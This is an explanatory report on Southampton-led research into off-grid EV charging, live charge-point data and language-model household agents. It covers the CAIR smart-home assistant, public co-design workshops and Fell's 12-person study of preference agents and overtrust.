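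### Off-grid charging and open data

Better route planning cannot help much where there are too few chargers. FEVER, a research programme led from Southampton by Andrew Cruden, a professor of energy technology, aims to build charging stations that run on renewable power without a grid connection. Stein is on the team, and FEVER helped to fund the route-planning research. Engineers on the programme are developing storage that combines different kinds of battery with supercapacitors, which charge and discharge very quickly. Social scientists are studying whether people will accept the stations. In 2024 the team demonstrated a simpler system, in which solar panels and a lead-acid battery supplied a car charger, at a farming conference and a university exhibition.

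FEVER's *Response to ‘Supercharging the EV transition’* (2026) urged the government to include off-grid charging in its policies and funding. The team welcomed a £10 million competition for off-grid chargers on major roads but thought the target too demanding for a new technology. Each site had to charge at least 12 cars at more than 150 kW each, or about 1.8 MW in total. The team also wanted the government to support chargers of 22 kW or less in places such as station and shopping-centre car parks, where twelve would need at most 264 kW. These would suit people who leave their cars for several hours but do little for the long-distance drivers in the 2022 survey. At 22 kW, adding 60 kWh to a battery takes nearly three hours, compared with 24 minutes at 150 kW.

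Drivers also need to know whether a charger is working and available before they reach it. In *Written Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero*, a 2026 reply to a government call for evidence, Arcanjo, Buermann and colleagues proposed a single free source of live data on all of Britain's roughly 119,000 public charge points. Regulations already require operators to publish such data, but each does so separately, often in inconsistent or unreliable forms. Developers must therefore deal with every operator in turn or buy the combined data from a commercial supplier. The service would cover prices, connectors and charging speeds, as well as whether each point was available, in use or broken. It would also give researchers access to past records where possible.

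A developer's experience supports the complaint. In *Beware of the leopard*, jhoneill (2025) describes asking charging companies for their data and finding that three had missed the legal deadline and had no feed. Sainsbury's provided access within 25 minutes of a phone call. Another operator, Believ, allowed only one request a second, each for a single charge point, and did not supply the ID numbers needed to make the requests.

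Live data could create a new problem if many agents respond to it in the same way. If two chargers become free at a service station, the agents of ten approaching drivers might send them all there, much as the household agents in Ramchurn's simulations all moved to the cheapest half-hour. Arcanjo and colleagues expect live data to help software predict queues, but a good prediction would have to allow for other drivers who have just received the same advice. Otherwise, the service would need a way to reserve a charger, which the proposal does not discuss.

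The team proposed much tighter limits on data from people's homes. Periyathambi, Dehghan and colleagues answered the same call on behalf of FEVER and the fellowship in *Written Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero*. They want car chargers, heat pumps and other large appliances to send their electricity use to the household's smart meter in a common format. The meter would keep the records for a month or two and release them only with the household's consent. It could not control the appliances. Network operators could use the data to plan for local peaks, and researchers could recruit volunteers for pilot studies. Periyathambi and colleagues say that the accompanying technical details need not include anything about how people live, but the electricity readings could still reveal which nights a car was away from home.

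## Household agents built on language models, 2024 to 2026

The route planner could learn only about features its designers had listed, and a driver whose child was ill could communicate this only by choosing a different route. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can interpret requests in ordinary words, gave Stein's team another way to find out what people want. A user can say what she wants, and why, without setting any weights.

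In the household example, charging the car at six o'clock cost £2.50 more than waiting and finished six hours sooner. The agent needs to know whether its owner would pay more than about 42p for each hour saved. Few people could answer that, but if the owner says "I'm on call tonight", a language model can infer that the car should start charging.

In 2024, Zhaoxing Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah proposed a framework for systems of agents built on language models. According to CCAIS's *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (2025), it combines easy conversation with two-way feedback and lets people change how they take part over time. The researchers suggest uses in transport, health care and education. They name four unsolved problems: modelling each person accurately, protecting that person's interests, keeping the system secure and explaining its decisions.

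These agents' decisions may be harder to explain than those of the older agents. If the language model turns the doctor's remark into a price of £1 an hour and lets the formula pick the charging time, she can see the price and correct it. If the model picks the time itself, it can still give a fluent reason, but that may not be the real reason for its choice.

The 2025 group paper, *Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models*, covered the same subject. It was on the programme of an Oxford workshop that September about how language models might achieve the older aims of multiagent research and what people who build the new agents could learn from that research.

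### One request to CAIR

The team applied the idea to the home in CAIR, a smart-home assistant. Li and Jan Buermann lead the project, according to the University of Southampton's *Citizen centric AI for resilient IoT systems*. ("IoT" is the internet of things, meaning household devices connected to a network.) CAIR is meant for vague requests that ordinary assistants handle badly. CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric AI for Resilient IoT Systems (CAIR)* describes how it works, and a single request might go as follows (the temperatures are invented):

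1. A woman says "Blueberry", the wake word, and then "make the room comfortable".
2. CAIR looks for a matching routine or setting in a store of her preferences.
3. If there is no direct match, a small language model works out what she probably means. It writes a command in JSON, a standard format made up of labelled fields. The command might name the living-room heating and a target of 20°C.
4. Another program translates the command into an instruction for the thermostat.
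5. She finds the room chilly and says "No, warmer". CAIR changes the setting at once and records the correction.
6. A second, even smaller model picks out new keywords and preferences from the correction and adds them to her profile.

Everything runs on a device in the home, so the heating does not depend on a company's server. This is closer to the citizen-centric design than the EVtonomy app was. The team trained the language model to produce JSON reliably because a misplaced bracket can stop a device from responding, but a correctly formatted command can still set the wrong temperature.

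CAIR checks the store before it uses the language model, so it could reuse a setting that no longer suits the user. Suppose the woman asked for more heat because she had flu, and CAIR recorded 23°C as "comfortable". When she makes the same request a month later, CAIR finds a match and heats the room to 23°C without using the language model to check whether anything has changed. The learning thermostats in Alan and colleagues' trial failed for a similar reason. CAIR has an advantage because she can explain her request, but it has to keep her explanation along with the number. It also needs a way to handle a partner who says "No, cooler" five minutes later.

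CCAIS calls CAIR private, trustworthy and resilient by design, but gives no test results. A useful trial would count the corrections people had to make over several months and check whether the number fell. CCAIS researchers won the Best Demonstration Award at AAMAS 2025, the main academic conference on autonomous agents, but the group mentions no award in its account of CAIR. A successful demonstration would also be weak evidence of how well a system works over months in a real home.

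### The public's ideas for agents

The team also asked people what kinds of agent they would like to see. Schneiders and colleagues describe three workshops held in 2024 and 2025. Eight members of the public came to the first and six to the second, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. After a short introduction to AI, they completed stories that began with waking up to find that an agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They then built models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and scrap paper, and described the good and bad effects each might have on a community.

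The two groups produced 14 models. In the third workshop, the researchers showed these to 43 people from government, industry, charities and AI research, split into five groups. Each group received two or three of the models and a workbook based on the earlier sessions. The groups placed their models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, according to when they thought each could be built and deployed. They also discussed whether the models would work, how to improve them, and what money and infrastructure they would need.

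Schneiders and colleagues report three difficulties. First, they found it hard to recruit a varied group and to give people a lasting part in the work, with some benefit beyond a shopping voucher. Second, experts and the public did not share a vocabulary, and people disagreed about what counts as AI. The introduction was meant to help, but the researchers admit that, as members of a computer science department, they may have steered people towards their own views. Third, an engineer cannot work out what to build from a Lego model and a story. The team proposes feasibility studies and prototypes for each idea, with repeated feedback from the people affected.

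Each workshop had new participants. This brought in more points of view, but nobody who made a model in the first two heard the experts discuss it in the third. If a retired man had designed an agent to check on neighbours living alone, and the experts had decided that it should report to the council, he could not have objected, even if he thought this ruined the idea. Schneiders and colleagues now recommend keeping the same people involved from the first idea to the finished system.

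### Twelve people and their agents

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) of University College London kept the same people involved throughout. He recruited 12 UK residents from an online panel, choosing them to vary in age, gender, access to low-carbon technology and experience of AI, and helped each create an agent that could represent their views on household energy.

Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, used the answers to write a description of the person. In an online interview of about an hour, the participant corrected and expanded this description. One said that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows". Another wanted the agent to take account of a health condition, in case it suggested turning the heating down. The participant and the agent then answered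 the same questions about energy, such as whether suppliers should be able to offer a cheap tariff that cuts off cookers and kettles in the early evening. If their answers differed greatly, GPT-5 used the participant's comments to revise the description, and the agent answered again when time allowed.

In a later survey, ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Fell classed eight of their comments from the end of the interviews as positive, two as mixed and two as critical. One participant said the agent had captured "pretty much 99%" of her views. Several thought their agent put their case better than they could.

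The later survey also contained five new scenarios, which Fell gave separately to the agents. This was a harder test, because in the interviews an agent often had a second try at a question after its description had been revised to fit the answer. Some agents took the same side as their owners every time, while at least one took the opposite side almost every time. There was only one case where an agent and its owner held strong and opposite views, but milder disagreements were common.

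The agents' mistakes followed a pattern. Some people chose "neither support nor oppose", but no agent did, and the agents were more likely to express strong opinions. People varied widely in how large a discount they wanted on solar power from a local school, from nothing to 10p a unit, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle. One scenario proposed charging all electric cars 25 per cent more slowly during long spells of low renewable generation. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents, which had no information about their owners' driving, wrote about the benefits to the grid.

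Agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed with one another, but a program can do well on those questions without knowing anything about the people. If 11 out of 12 people oppose a plan, a program that answers "oppose" for everyone will be right 11 times. If the group splits evenly, it will be right only six times. Fell concludes that the agents matched people best on the questions where their personal descriptions mattered least.

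Correcting an agent could also make it overgeneralise. One participant opposed a social tariff, which is a cheaper rate for people on benefits, preferring other ways of helping. The revised agent then opposed a different plan that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about that plan.

Fell suggests several reasons why people trusted their agents anyway. They had mostly seen tests that ended well, and they may have been fond of something they had helped to make. People also tend to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. An agent that says it values choice and transparency will sound right to almost anyone. Some participants changed their minds after reading the agent's answer. One had supported making a social tariff cheaper at certain times of day, but when the agent pointed out that some households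 could not easily shift their use, the participant decided it had captured "everything that I would want". Fell calls the combined effect an "overtrust engine".

The study has limits, most of which Fell acknowledges. It involved only one model and 12 people, all of whom had used a language model before. Views on unfamiliar subjects shift, so some people might have disagreed with their own answers a few weeks later. No comparison group used agents it had not helped to design. Almost all the participants liked the first description of themselves, before they had corrected anything, so much of their trust may have come from reading a flattering and plausible account. The evidence that people trusted their agents too readily is therefore stronger than the evidence that taking part in the design was the cause.

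### Trust and auditing

Stein and Yazdanpanah argue that society will gain the benefits of multiagent systems only if citizens can trust them. Fell's participants trusted their agents, though several should not have. If success were measured by asking users whether they felt well represented, his agents would have succeeded. The better aim is for people to trust an agent only as much as is warranted, which sometimes means trusting it less.

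Requiring systems to be citizen-auditable could help, although explaining individual decisions would not be enough. Each of Fell's participants could read their own agent's reasons and find them sensible, but could not see that the other agents' output was much the same. To detect this, someone has to compare many agents with many people. The preference aggregator in the 2023 design, which pools anonymised data, would be well placed to do so. It would need answers directly from people, since pooling the agents' answers would only reproduce their shared bias.

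In such an audit, the agent might ask its owner a new question every few weeks and record her answer before showing its own. After 20 questions, its answers might have matched hers 14 times. If the aggregator reports that the most popular answer to each question would have matched hers 13 times, the agent's information about her has improved one answer in 20. If she also gives the same answer 17 times out of 20 when asked again later, no agent could be expected to do much better than 17. She could reasonably let this agent advise her but not act alone.

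Fell similarly suggests that developers could restrict agents to decisions on which they have shown good agreement. His participants also wanted agents to begin as advisers and earn more freedom. But many were attracted to the idea because they found energy tariffs tedious, and a person who does not want to think about tariffs may not check the advice carefully. CAIR's spoken corrections have the same weakness, because a user will notice that her living room is cold, but not that her agent has agreed to slower charging on terms she would have refused.

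Agents that behave alike could also mislead the people who consult them. Suppose five households want discounts on the school's solar power of nothing, 2p, 5p, 8p and 10p, and all five agents ask for 5p. The average is correct, but the school never learns that one family would have paid full price to support it. A government that asked Fell's agents about slower car charging would have overestimated public support. The same problem could affect *Generative Occupants*, a project listed by CCAIS that simulates a building's energy use with language-model agents as the occupants. If they all behave like an average person, the simulation may get total demand about right but misjudge the peaks.

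### Ethical preferences and the work with Ramchurn

Much of the team's connection with Ramchurn in this period was through RAi UK, which helped fund the paper on the workshops, along with the fellowship and FEVER. Stein's team also submitted written evidence to Parliament on human rights and AI, and Kiden gave a presentation there.

The closest research collaboration is with Jayati Deshmukh, a CCAIS researcher who studies how software agents can act on people's ethical views. *Ethical Alignment in Citizen-Centric AI*, which Deshmukh wrote with Yazdanpanah, Stein and Timothy Norman, set out the plan in 2024. Ramchurn then joined Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah, Stein and Zijie Liang on a talk at the 2025 Oxford workshop about using language models and serious games (games with a purpose beyond entertainment) to find out what people think is right. A conference paper by Ramchurn, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah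 and Stein followed in 2026.

The 2024 plan has four parts: expressing ethical principles in a form that software can use, learning which ones each person holds, combining them for a group, and checking a system's decisions against the result. The checks would run as a layer on top of an existing system, such as a home energy manager. Deshmukh and colleagues describe how such a manager might follow each of three traditions in moral philosophy. A utilitarian agent would look for the best outcome for the whole building. A virtue-ethics agent might try to be environmentally friendly and use renewable power first. A deontological agent would follow set rules about the weather, comfort and cost.

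People rarely describe their views in these terms, so Deshmukh and colleagues suggest watching what they do, having them play games, or having a language model interview them and ask for their reasons. They warn that people may give the answer they think they should, and that views change. For example, a driver who cares mainly about speed may become more cautious after an accident. Groups are even harder because their members can disagree. If some passengers in a self-driving electric car want an expensive green charger and others want a cheaper one that uses fossil fuels, the software needs a compromise, which may rest on a principle that none of them holds.

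Fell's results also suggest that an energy agent would have to ask about its owner's circumstances, even if it had an accurate account of their values. When his agents lacked details about a person's life, they inferred answers from that person's "core values" and were often wrong. They assumed that somebody who cared about fairness would want a social tariff, and were slow to revise this even after the participant objected. Two people can share a principle and still disagree about a policy, because one of them has a sick child or expects to need the car at night.
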